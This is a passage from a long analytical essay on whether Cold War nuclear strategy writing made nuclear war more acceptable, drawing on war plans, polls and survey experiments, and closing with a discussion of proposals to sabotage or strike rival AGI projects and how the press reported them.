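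Soviet military writing may also have influenced PD-59. A Pentagon review had concluded that the Soviet Union had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war", and the directive was meant to persuade Soviet leaders that they could not win. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, thought officials might be giving too much weight to Soviet military literature. He remarked that a Soviet reader of American military writing could easily reach the same conclusion about the United States. Research since the Cold War suggests that he was right and that Soviet leaders did not believe either side could win. If so, officials in Washington mistook the published views of some Soviet officers for those of the Soviet government, and planned accordingly.

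PD-59 added options for using nuclear weapons, though whether it reduced the planned killing is much less certain. It gave priority to military and command targets, but every SIOP had done the same, and it kept attacks on Soviet industry in reserve. Amadae found that Brzezinski's aides deliberately removed the option of destroying cities from a version they prepared for wider distribution.

PD-59 may not have changed the forces much either. Odom himself later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence" was done to carry out the new doctrine. President Reagan replaced the directive with a similar one in October 1981, and the National Security Archive concludes that PD-59 and NSDM-242 together were the model for later target planning. Both judgements can be true, because a directive can shape later ones without giving commanders the satellites and radios they would need to carry it out.

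### How much the theorists mattered

In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that people have greatly exaggerated the influence of American defence and foreign policy intellectuals from the 1940s to the 1970s. In his account, these intellectuals seldom determined what governments did; politicians chose policies for political reasons, and the intellectuals supplied arguments, often after the fact, that made the policies look reasonable.

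Much of the evidence supports him. Officers wrote the first SIOP without the defence intellectuals' theories of limited war. McNamara adopted "no cities" and dropped it within a few years, like a political slogan that had become a liability. The Strategic Air Command's treatment of the city option suggests that even presidents had limited influence over the plan, and that academics had even less. During the Carter years the Joint Chiefs complained that they lacked the forces to carry out what Janne Nolan, a scholar of international security, called "elaborate civilian fantasies".

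The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green, writing about the 1970s, finds that American leaders never accepted a theory many academics favoured, that mutual assured destruction would make the nuclear competition pointless. They went on building weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles. But their worries were close to what Albert Wohlstetter had written about a "delicate" balance, so they may simply have listened to the theorists they already agreed with.

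Amadae takes almost the opposite view from Kuklick, arguing that the logic of game theory itself pushed American policy towards PD-59. In her account, Schelling defended mutual assured destruction but modelled the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by exploiting the other's restraint. A strategist who accepts that model has no good reason to settle for a balance. The threat to retaliate is also a problem, because killing millions of Soviet civilians achieves nothing once deterrence has failed. A planner who insists that every act serve a purpose will therefore look for a way to win and end up with escalation dominance.

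Amadae traces game theory's influence on PD-59 mainly through Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst who later became Carter's Secretary of Energy. Brzezinski's staff consulted him as a "source of support", and Brzezinski told Carter that Schlesinger's effort in 1974 had set the basic direction towards more flexibility. This is good evidence that Schlesinger influenced PD-59, but weaker evidence that game theory did. In some of the documents Amadae cites, Brzezinski's aides rejected Schelling's use of limited strikes to affect an enemy's mind. They preferred what they called the first principle of war, destroying the enemy's army, which generals believed in long before game theory existed. Carter also had other reasons to toughen his policy by 1980, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

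Kuklick's view fits 1960 very well but fits the instructions of October 1961 rather badly. In 1974 and 1980, civilian strategists clearly helped write the government's orders, but the military decided much of what those orders meant. Most of the traceable influence came through people with government jobs or security clearances.

### What officials did when they played at nuclear war

No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so we can't directly observe whether strategic ideas made presidents readier to do so. War games offer some indirect evidence. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified records of about two dozen American political-military games, mostly from the 1960s. The players, who included officials and officers, had to decide what the United States should do in an imaginary crisis.

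Pauly found that the war-game players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. He considers five possible reasons: fear of retaliation, doubts that the weapons would be useful, unwillingness to set a precedent, worry about the country's reputation, and moral objections. These are hard to separate, since someone who thinks a strike would be wrong may find it easier to tell colleagues that it would be impractical. The RAND staff whose 1950s games contained little moral language seem to have done the same.

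The games are evidence against the idea that regular contact with nuclear planning makes officials eager to use the weapons. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody compared players who had absorbed strategic theory with similar players who hadn't. A game also lacks the fear and exhaustion of a real crisis, which could make a leader more or less willing to use nuclear weapons.

The presidents' known private reactions support the same conclusion as the games. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* recounts that Kennedy, dismayed by what was probably a briefing on the results of a nuclear war, said to his Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race." Eisenhower and Nixon were also alarmed. All three kept the plans, so nuclear war remained possible to plan for even though they did not find it easy to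 accept.

### Karaganov and the Russian doctrine

A recent Russian case looks at first like a much simpler example of influence. In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a well-connected foreign policy scholar in Moscow, argued in an article called "A Difficult but Necessary Decision" that the West had lost its fear of nuclear war and that Russia had to restore it by lowering its threshold for nuclear use and moving up the escalation ladder. If warnings failed, he wrote, Russia should strike targets in several European countries. He thought the United States probably would not retaliate, because no sane president would sacrifice an American city for a Polish one.

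Other Russian experts publicly disagreed with Karaganov. Ivan Timofeev, of the Russian International Affairs Council, argued that a strike would not make the West back down and would leave Russia worse off politically. Alexei Arbatov and two colleagues at a Moscow research institute warned that no one could count on keeping a nuclear war limited. But Dmitri Trenin, a former head of the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office, was more sympathetic. The article made limited nuclear use easier to discuss, but in much of that discussion Russians explained why it would be a disaster.

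In October 2023 Karaganov asked Vladimir Putin at a public forum whether Russia should change its nuclear doctrine, and Putin answered that he saw no need. The following June, at another public session moderated by Karaganov, Putin said the doctrine could change. He announced proposed revisions in September 2024 and approved a new text on 19 November.

The new doctrine widened the stated conditions for nuclear use. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new one required only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also said that Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear country supported by a nuclear one as a joint attack, which plainly described Ukraine and its Western allies.

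Karaganov's article came before Russia revised its nuclear doctrine, and he had an unusually direct channel to the president. But Putin had an obvious reason to issue a warning whether or not Karaganov had written anything. Ukraine was attacking Russian territory with drones, and its allies had spent months debating whether to let it use their long-range missiles there. Putin approved the revision two days after news broke that the United States had agreed to this. The revised doctrine still described nuclear weapons as a means of deterrence and did not adopt Karaganov's proposal to hit some European countries in order to frighten the rest.

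As of October 2026, no publicly known document shows that the article influenced the revision. Putin may have been persuaded by it, found it useful to have a scholar make threats more extreme than his own, or paid it little attention. The drafting papers that might settle the question are secret. Even in the United States, which has a freedom of information law, historians waited more than forty years for a reasonably full version of the official history of SIOP-63.

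## Whether it made the public more willing to accept nuclear war

If strategists made nuclear war more acceptable to the public, Americans should have been less willing to accept it before the strategists began to publish. The polls suggest the reverse. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). By 2015 only 46 percent thought it had been right. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* compares the answers to a more detailed question about what the United States should have done:

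| Answer | November 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Use no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Demonstrate a bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Drop both bombs, as Truman did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly use many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |

In 1945 about three in four Americans wanted at least as much atomic bombing as Truman had ordered, but by 2015 fewer than one in three did. NSC 68, a secret U.S. policy paper from 1950, predicted that Americans "would probably rally in support" of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, although many would doubt that it was just (quoted in Schwartz 2024).

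A fall this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that strategy writing greatly increased acceptance. But the writing could have had a smaller effect that other changes outweighed. Japan became an ally, the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and people who judge a war seventy years later have no relatives fighting in it.

### The shelter debate of 1961–62

Kahn had been recommending shelters since 1958, but most Americans paid attention to them only when a crisis over Berlin made war seem close. President Kennedy called for a national shelter programme in May 1961. In a televised speech about Berlin that July, he asked Congress for another $207 million for civil defense. *Life* magazine printed plans for home shelters in September and told readers that 97 people out of 100 could be saved. The historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that the government received a deluge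 of panicky requests, hastily prepared a booklet and distributed 35 million copies. That was about two for every three households.

Few families built shelters. By a common estimate, Americans had about 200,000 home shelters by the mid-1960s, or fewer than one for every 250 households. In 1961 Congress granted the money Kennedy wanted, but the next year it cut his much larger request by more than four-fifths.

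The campaign made people think in some detail about surviving a nuclear war, and many disliked what they imagined. In September 1961 a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, appalled other clergymen by arguing in the Catholic magazine *America* that a father could rightly use force to keep his neighbours out of the family shelter. Meanwhile the peace movement was growing. Women Strike for Peace, which began in Washington in 1961, soon organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities, and in February 1962 5,000 students went to the capital to protest against nuclear testing and the arms race.

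This is weak evidence that open talk of fighting a nuclear war turns people against it. The Soviet Union had also resumed testing in September 1961, and fallout frightened parents whether or not they had heard of Kahn. The small number of shelters is also weak evidence of what people thought about war, because shelters were expensive, people in flats had nowhere to dig one, and the Berlin crisis eased before many families had decided whether to build one.

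Public worry had been high well before the shelter campaign. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did.

### The quiet years

Most people then stopped talking about nuclear war, which neither view easily explains. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. When a 1969 poll asked Americans for the two or three most important national problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. If strategy writing makes nuclear war acceptable, the public should have become more willing to fight one. Protests should have continued if such writing provokes opposition, since Kahn published *On Escalation* in 1965 and officials went on revising the war plans.

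The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but that year's test ban treaty had moved testing underground, where it no longer contaminated milk with fallout. Boyer also attributes the decline in public concern about nuclear weapons to the easing of the Cold War, hopes for nuclear power, and the Vietnam War, which became the focus of protest.

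He also holds the strategists partly responsible. Their abstract vocabulary made the weapons seem less real, and deterrence theory offered the comforting idea that governments were building missiles so that nobody would fire them. The arms race would supposedly end in a stable stalemate once each side could destroy the other after any attack. Even the student radicals of the 1960s assumed the managers in Washington would be rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

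If Boyer is right, strategy writing mainly made nuclear war seem less likely to the public, without making it more acceptable. A calm public could still make it easier for officials to plan for war, because it would not ask what the plans were. Philip Green had a similar worry about deference to experts.

It is hard to say how much the strategists contributed. Boyer's evidence is mostly what observers said at the time, and he notes that only people who followed politics closely would have recognised even one or two strategists' names. The timing also fits the treaty better. Strategists had been publishing for years while the public was frightened, and the fear faded within months of the Senate approving the treaty.

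### "Victory Is Possible" and the nuclear freeze

In the summer of 1980, around the time Carter signed PD-59, Colin Gray and Keith Payne published "Victory Is Possible" in *Foreign Policy*. They argued that an American threat to use nuclear weapons on behalf of allies was not believable unless the United States had a plan for winning. They wanted the plan to aim at destroying the Soviet state's ability to rule, while missile defenses, civil defense and attacks on Soviet weapons limited the damage to the United States. They thought these measures might hold American deaths to about 20 million, roughly one person in eleven.

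This was Kahn's argument about Type II deterrence with the word "victory" added. It attracted far more hostility once Ronald Reagan became president and people in his administration talked similarly. The most famous remark came from the Pentagon official T. K. Jones, who told the journalist Robert Scheer how to survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it", he said, and Scheer titled his 1982 book *With Enough Shovels*.

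The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 a crowd that most estimates put at between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That year, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on one. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983.

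Campaigners constantly quoted talk of surviving a nuclear war, which clearly helped the movement but didn't start it. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had circulated the movement's founding appeal in the spring of 1980, before Gray and Payne's article appeared, and Boyer sees activism stirring in the late 1970s. The collapse of arms control, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's military build-up would have alarmed people anyway. Jones could also have formed his views without reading *Foreign Policy*, since he had studied Soviet civil defense at Boeing in the 1970s.

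The best evidence of a backlash is that officials changed how they talked. In April 1982 Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he repeated the line for years. By then most of the public agreed with him. The pollsters Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in 1984 that 89 percent of Americans thought an all-out nuclear war would have no winner and would destroy both countries. Strategists had been publishing books and articles about limiting and surviving nuclear war for a quarter of a century, but they had failed to persuade most Americans that an all-out war was survivable.

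The movement may not have made a war less likely, however. In *The Nuclear Seduction*, Schwartz and Derber (1989) complained that the freeze campaign, like its opponents, concentrated on weapons. They thought that even a 90 percent cut in nuclear arsenals would leave much the same danger, because a war was most likely to grow out of the superpowers' conflicts in other countries, which few people in the peace movement protested against for that reason.

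### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Administration officials feared it would turn people against Reagan's policies, and campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped it would.

Eisenhower's officials had similar fears about *On the Beach*. In December 1959 the director of civil defense told the cabinet that the film was "very harmful" because it made people feel that preparing was hopeless. The State Department and the government's information agency worried that audiences would want to ban nuclear weapons.

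Researchers knew when *The Day After* would be broadcast, so they could measure its effect by questioning people before and after it. They mostly found small changes. Viewers thought more about nuclear war and tended to be less hopeful about surviving one, but few changed their minds about arms policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, for example, found only modest political effects.

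One reason may be that most viewers already believed what the film showed. The share of people who thought nobody could win a nuclear war was near 90 percent, so it had little room to rise. Still, if a two-hour television film showing burning cities, argued over nationally before and after it aired, changed opinion so little, a strategy book that 30,000 people bought probably had an even smaller direct effect on the general public.

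The film may have mattered more to Reagan. He saw it in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He was already saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the diary entry is better evidence of how he felt than of a change in policy.

### How the nuclear taboo grew

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers the best-known explanation of why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. She attributes part of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, the norm that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain the restraint, because the United States also didn't use nuclear weapons in several wars against countries that had none, including Vietnam. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint today is that "we think of them as different from conventional weapons".

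Tannenwald looks for the taboo in what officials said to each other as well as in what they did. In 1945 American leaders felt little need to justify using an atomic bomb rather than another large bomb. By the Korean War some officials treated it as a special kind of weapon, which annoyed others. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. By the Gulf War of 1991, hardly anyone in the government seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

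In her account, several groups and events helped spread the taboo. Protest movements in the 1950s made people associate the bomb with fallout and genetic damage. Countries without nuclear weapons condemned them at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union, which was behind in the arms race, encouraged the condemnation out of self-interest. Each crisis that ended without nuclear use then made it harder for any country to be the first to break the precedent.

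Much of this happened while Kahn and the others were publishing. If their writing weakened the taboo, other influences outweighed it. Their writing may also have strengthened the taboo in some ways, since Schelling and Kahn both defended the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. But "Victory Is Possible" and plans for limited strikes treated nuclear weapons as something a president might have good reason to use. A person who believes this may still feel strongly that nuclear use is bad, but she cannot regard it as wrong no matter what it would achieve.

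T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call the restraint a tradition. He argues that governments hold back largely because they care about their reputations and don't want to set a precedent. A tradition leaves more room for exceptions, because a government worried about precedent can be persuaded to use nuclear weapons if the stakes are high enough or if someone else has used them first.

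### What Americans choose in experiments

Around 2010, researchers began testing whether ordinary Americans felt anything like a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked them to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, which the president could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. Either attack would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory, roughly one in five respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did.

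People don't usually treat a taboo that way. Few Americans would eat human flesh because it was twice as nutritious as beef. Press and colleagues concluded that the aversion was weak and that people mainly judged the weapons by their military usefulness. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mostly because it might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, which fits a tradition of non-use better than a taboo. But people were not indifferent either. Only one in five chose nuclear weapons when the chances of success and the deaths were equal, whereas indifferent people would presumably have split about evenly.

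Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a much harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story that recreated Truman's dilemma. In the story, Iran has attacked an American warship, Congress has declared war, and more than 10,000 Americans have died. The president can send troops to Tehran, which would likely lead to 20,000 more American deaths, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

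Most respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to the invasion. Fewer than half preferred one that would kill 2 million, but 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. So at least a tenth would have approved of a strike they would not have chosen. In 1950, NSC 68 predicted a similar rally. The result suggests that a president's decision could make a nuclear attack much more acceptable to the public after the fact.

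The reasons people gave don't sound much like nuclear strategy. Supporters of the strike tended to favour the death penalty and believe in retribution, and most of them said the Iranian people were partly to blame for not overthrowing their government. One wrote, "Kill the cockroaches". In another version, respondents could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader with a spiritual role but no political power. The deal would have saved the American soldiers too, so Kahn would have thought the strike a very bad calculation, but 40.3 percent still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians, almost as many as the 41.1 percent who accepted the deal.

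### Replications and objections

Later studies confirm that many people will choose a nuclear strike in a survey, but the number varies a good deal. In the 2024 Iran study by Slovic and colleagues, support was much lower than in 2015. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, and about 85 percent had been to college, so the result doesn't show that Americans had become more peaceful.

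The new study also casts doubt on whether people weighed military benefits consistently. A strike that saved 8,000 soldiers was more popular when it reduced American deaths from 8,000 to none than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000.

The results extend beyond Americans and their own government's weapons. In Lawfare, Schwartz described experiments in the United States and India in which 37 to 54 percent of people supported nuclear use by a foreign country. Support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when the respondent's own country did. However, none of the imaginary targets could hit back with nuclear weapons, as either superpower could have in the war Kahn was writing about.

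Critics object that such a story leaves out much of what restrains people in real life. Participants are told the strike will probably work, have a few minutes to decide, and hear from no one who thinks it would be a crime. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment in 2020 and found Americans more sensitive to the laws of war than the original had suggested. An article in War on the Rocks points out that Iran started the war in the story, and that Americans might be much less willing to support a nuclear attack if their country had struck first.

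*Nuclear Shibboleths*, in the journal *International Organization*, accepts that the surveys have produced an "impressive, if contested" body of evidence but criticises the theory behind them. People can give the same answer against nuclear use in a survey for different reasons, and those reasons can affect whether they later change their minds. Someone who objects only to the number of civilians a nuclear weapon would kill may accept a small, accurate one, while someone who rejects nuclear weapons as such will not. Strategists who write about limited strikes address the objection about civilian deaths, so their work might persuade the first person even if it has no effect on the second.

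The surveys also measure willingness to use nuclear weapons at only one point in time. Nobody ran the same experiment in 1955, so willingness in 2015 may have been higher or lower than before Kahn published. The Hiroshima polls suggest it was lower, but they were about a past war, a weakness Sagan and Valentino designed their experiment to avoid.

### Whether arguments change people's minds

A few studies are more relevant to the dispute over strategy writing because they examine the effect of what prominent people say. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) thought that fictional scenarios had stripped nuclear weapons of their political context, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons. Those statements openly challenged the norms against using and spreading the weapons.

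This makes the test more realistic, but party loyalty may move a Republican who hears Trump question the taboo towards his view, and a Democrat away from it, regardless of his argument. Kahn had no party behind him, and most of his readers had no reason to agree with him except what he wrote. Sagan and Valentino's later experiment on arguments and counter-arguments is closer to what happened in the 1960s, when anyone who heard about Kahn probably heard from his critics too. But the messages in that experiment are about whether to use nuclear weapons, while Kahn's critics objected to long, detached descriptions of how to use them.

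### An experiment on reading strategy

An experiment could test the normalization thesis more directly by assigning people at random to read one of these four texts:

1. A passage in Kahn's manner about how a limited nuclear war might start, proceed and end.
2. A passage with the same events and the same number of deaths, in plain language that describes what happens to the victims.
3. The first passage followed by a critic's reply.
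4. A passage of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as railways.

Afterwards everyone would answer separate questions about whether a nuclear war could happen, whether governments should plan for one, whether starting one could ever be right, and how likely one is. Kahn would have a good defence if the first group became more willing to plan but no more willing to approve of a strike. If the group also became more willing to approve of a strike, his critics would have the evidence they have lacked.

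Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of detached language, because both would read the same facts. The researchers should also ask how many people each reader expects a nuclear war to kill. Readers of Kahn might accept a strike more readily because they now expect fewer deaths, which was Peierls's point about calculation. If they accept it more readily but expect as many deaths as everyone else, familiarity is the more likely explanation.

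The study would have to be fairly large. If 30 percent of the railway group would approve of a strike, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 5,600 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 35 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise to 32 percent would take about 8,400 in each group. Even an effect that small could matter in a country where elections are often closer than two percentage points.

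Researchers would also need to question people again several months later, because a change in attitude may not last. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and found them more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer wondered whether the students were like drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and speed up again a few miles later.

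## Whether writing about strikes on AGI projects carries the same risk

Researchers who ran that experiment today could use newer texts than Kahn's. Since 2023, several writers have publicly discussed whether governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb the data centers of a country building a dangerous AI system. Most worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks, or about superintelligence, which would exceed human ability in nearly every field. They don't propose using nuclear weapons, but the two countries they write about most, the United States and China, both have them.

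A strike on an AGI project would usually be preventive, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability rather than to stop an attack already under way. Von Neumann wanted a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, but Schelling and most of the other well-known strategists did not. Some of the writing about AGI projects therefore goes further than theirs in this respect, though the weapons it discusses are far smaller.

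### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early proposal for such strikes in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He thinks a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone, so he wanted governments to agree to stop all large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI systems, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement carried on, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should accept some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he was recommending nuclear attacks on data centers, which he denied.

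Yudkowsky's conclusion follows fairly easily from his premise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an airstrike has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, and that it eliminates the project's chance of killing all eight billion. The strike kills 50 million people on average, so it saves lives on balance if the project had more than about a 0.6 percent chance of killing everyone. If the strike only delays the project and removes a quarter of the danger, the threshold rises to 2.5 percent. Yudkowsky's own estimate is far above both figures. Someone who puts the danger at one in a million would think the same strike monstrous. The case for a strike therefore depends almost entirely on an estimate that nobody knows how to check, which was Philip Green's complaint about Kahn's "likely" attack.

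In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and openly modelled it on mutual assured destruction. Schmidt had also written two books about AI with Henry Kissinger, who had made his name by defending limited nuclear war.

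*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the argument on a discussion forum, says that a state rushing to build a superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it. If it keeps control, it can threaten the others' survival. Rivals have a reason to wreck the project in either case, and a state that expects them to do so has a reason not to start. The argument includes an escalation ladder, much shorter than Kahn's, that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to possible physical strikes.

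On 27 August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the government, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Most of the report is about how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. One of the nine recommendations in its summary is to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how" the American government might step in to keep China from building AGI.

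| Text | Who might attack | What might provoke the attack | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Countries that had signed a treaty | Large training runs outside the treaty | A worldwide ban that governments would enforce by force if necessary |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Any rival of the leading state | A bid for AI dominance | A deterrent that both sides understand |
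| CNAS, 2026 | The United States | China nearing or reaching AGI | An exercise to work out when and how to intervene |

Yudkowsky's treaty would bind the United States as well as China, and he called anyone who talked of an arms race a fool. This would do little to reassure a government that had refused to sign, but his proposal gives no country a reason to get ahead in building AGI. The other two texts assume rivalry between countries, so they are closer to the Cold War literature.

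### "Already describes"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM "already describes" the strategic position of the leading AI powers. This claim is their best defence against the charge that they are encouraging sabotage, because it implies that the incentives for sabotage exist whether or not anybody writes about them. Albert Wohlstetter similarly thought the nuclear balance was already precarious before he wrote about it.

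They also defend their ladder as a way to prevent miscalculation. If governments have discussed the possible steps beforehand, they are less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Kahn defended his ladder in similar terms, and he thought public discussion had taught his audiences to reach for the hot line.

It is hard to rely fully on both defences. If governments already understand the position, explaining it adds little clarity, and if they don't, MAIM describes what they would do only once somebody had explained it to them. One could reply that the incentives are real but officials have been slow to notice them. That is coherent, but it means that drawing attention to the incentives may make sabotage more likely as well as easier to interpret.

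The wording also varies in strength. The forum summary says that threatened states "may preventively sabotage" a rival's project, while the paper's abstract says that any aggressive bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage". The summary's version is a reasonable warning, but the abstract's is a prediction about what governments will do in a situation that none of them has faced.

As of October 2026, no government is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI project to prevent AGI. The threat of sabotage may be working as a deterrent, no project may have looked close enough to success, or governments may not think about AI this way. Historians have the same trouble explaining the long nuclear peace, because it fits almost any theory of deterrence.

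Covert sabotage, one of the lower rungs, also works poorly as a signal. Its secrecy lets the attacker deny it, but a signal has to be understood by its target. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, the sabotage has delayed the project without deterring anybody. It is more dangerous to mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. Complicated computer systems often fail on their own, and a government that has read about MAIM may suspect an enemy. Kahn's lower rungs were somewhat harder to misread because they were mostly public acts, such as a speech or a call-up of reserves.

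### Objections to MAIM

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued soon after the paper appeared that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government may not know how far a rival's AI project has got. Even if it does know, it may doubt that sabotage will stop the project for long.

MIRI's researchers agreed that governments should prevent a race to superintelligence, but thought MAIM did not yet meet the conditions for deterrence. They wanted a red line that both sides could see, set well before the danger. A government that waits until AI systems are rapidly improving their successors may act too late.

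Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions, and reviews the grounds for them. Separating the claims is useful because the argument moves quickly from a government's fear to its use of force. A government may well fear a rival's superintelligence, but that doesn't mean it would attack a nuclear power to prevent one, or that the rival would give up if attacked.

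A simple model shows why these doubts matter more for MAIM than they did for nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country gains *G* if its project succeeds, loses *L* if sabotage stops the project, and neither gains nor loses if it holds back. If *q* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is better on average than holding back when (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*. So the threat of sabotage deters the country only if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

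In the nuclear case the loss was far larger than any gain. If *L* is ten times *G*, a retaliation chance of about 9 percent is enough to deter. This is one reason a rather doubtful threat to destroy the Soviet Union could still be effective. In MAIM the ratio may well be reversed, because the loser loses only a project and can start another, while the winner might dominate the world. If *G* is ten times *L*, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to deter.

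Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing the project in time, an 80 percent chance of deciding to act if it notices, and an 80 percent chance of stopping the project if it acts. Its overall chance of stopping the project is then about 51 percent, which is not nearly enough to deter the builder. If superintelligence is more valuable, rivals have a stronger reason to sabotage it, but it is also harder to deter anybody from building it.

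The rival could try more than once. If four attempts each had an independent 51 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94 percent. But the attempts would not be fully independent, because an intelligence service that misses a project once may keep missing it for the same reason. The other way to strengthen the threat is to increase *L*, by letting the other side expect that sabotage could grow into a war. This raises again Kahn's problem with Type II deterrence, which is that the threat becomes more effective by becoming more dangerous to everybody.

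Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option". They argued, roughly, that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, that governments can clarify the lines over time, and that a very large AI project is hard to hide from foreign spies. They also thought the alternatives were worse, because an unrestrained race would leave the same incentives for sabotage and a treaty without means of enforcement might not hold.

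This is a good answer to anyone who would reject MAIM because it is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence was also full of ambiguity, and the superpowers still avoided nuclear war. But if the model is right, MAIM can tolerate much less ambiguity than nuclear deterrence could. Calling MAIM "our best option" also recommends it to governments, so anyone who does so can no longer reply that they are only describing the world.

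### From an exercise to a bombing

The public reaction to the CNAS report is a recent example of something that often happened to Kahn. The report's summary doesn't mention strikes. *Sharper* (2026), a CNAS newsletter published a week later, introduces the report as a study of how competition would play out and what "choices and risks" both sides would face.

But Stokes does discuss attacks in the body of the report. He considers infiltration and cyberattacks, then bombing, which he calls the "final option" and says would be "the most dangerous" and cross a major threshold. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in early September that he wanted the US government to consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centers before China had AGI. The article describes one passage reasonably well but gives a misleading impression of the report's emphasis.

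Later versions of the proposal were stronger, though Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider". A week later, the headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that instruction to Stokes. On the same day, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) stated in German that the United States "should" bomb the data centers. In Bulgaria, the headline of Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* described an Obama adviser as calling for the bombing if the United States lost the AI race.

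Wilkins wrote that a country that had fallen behind "could" try to sabotage the leader's systems, while TechRadar introduced the same quotation with "should". Both articles reported that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable, but CNAS describes the report as imagining a world with AGI "instead of making a technological judgment" about whether it will arrive. Readers who mistake this scenario for a forecast are likely to read the report's list of possible responses as a plan.

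OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a machine-written database entry that carries a disclaimer about the OECD's official views, goes further. It calls the report a proposal and lists it as a hazard because the use of force the report discusses could plausibly lead to severe harm. This comes close to classifying the writing itself as a danger.

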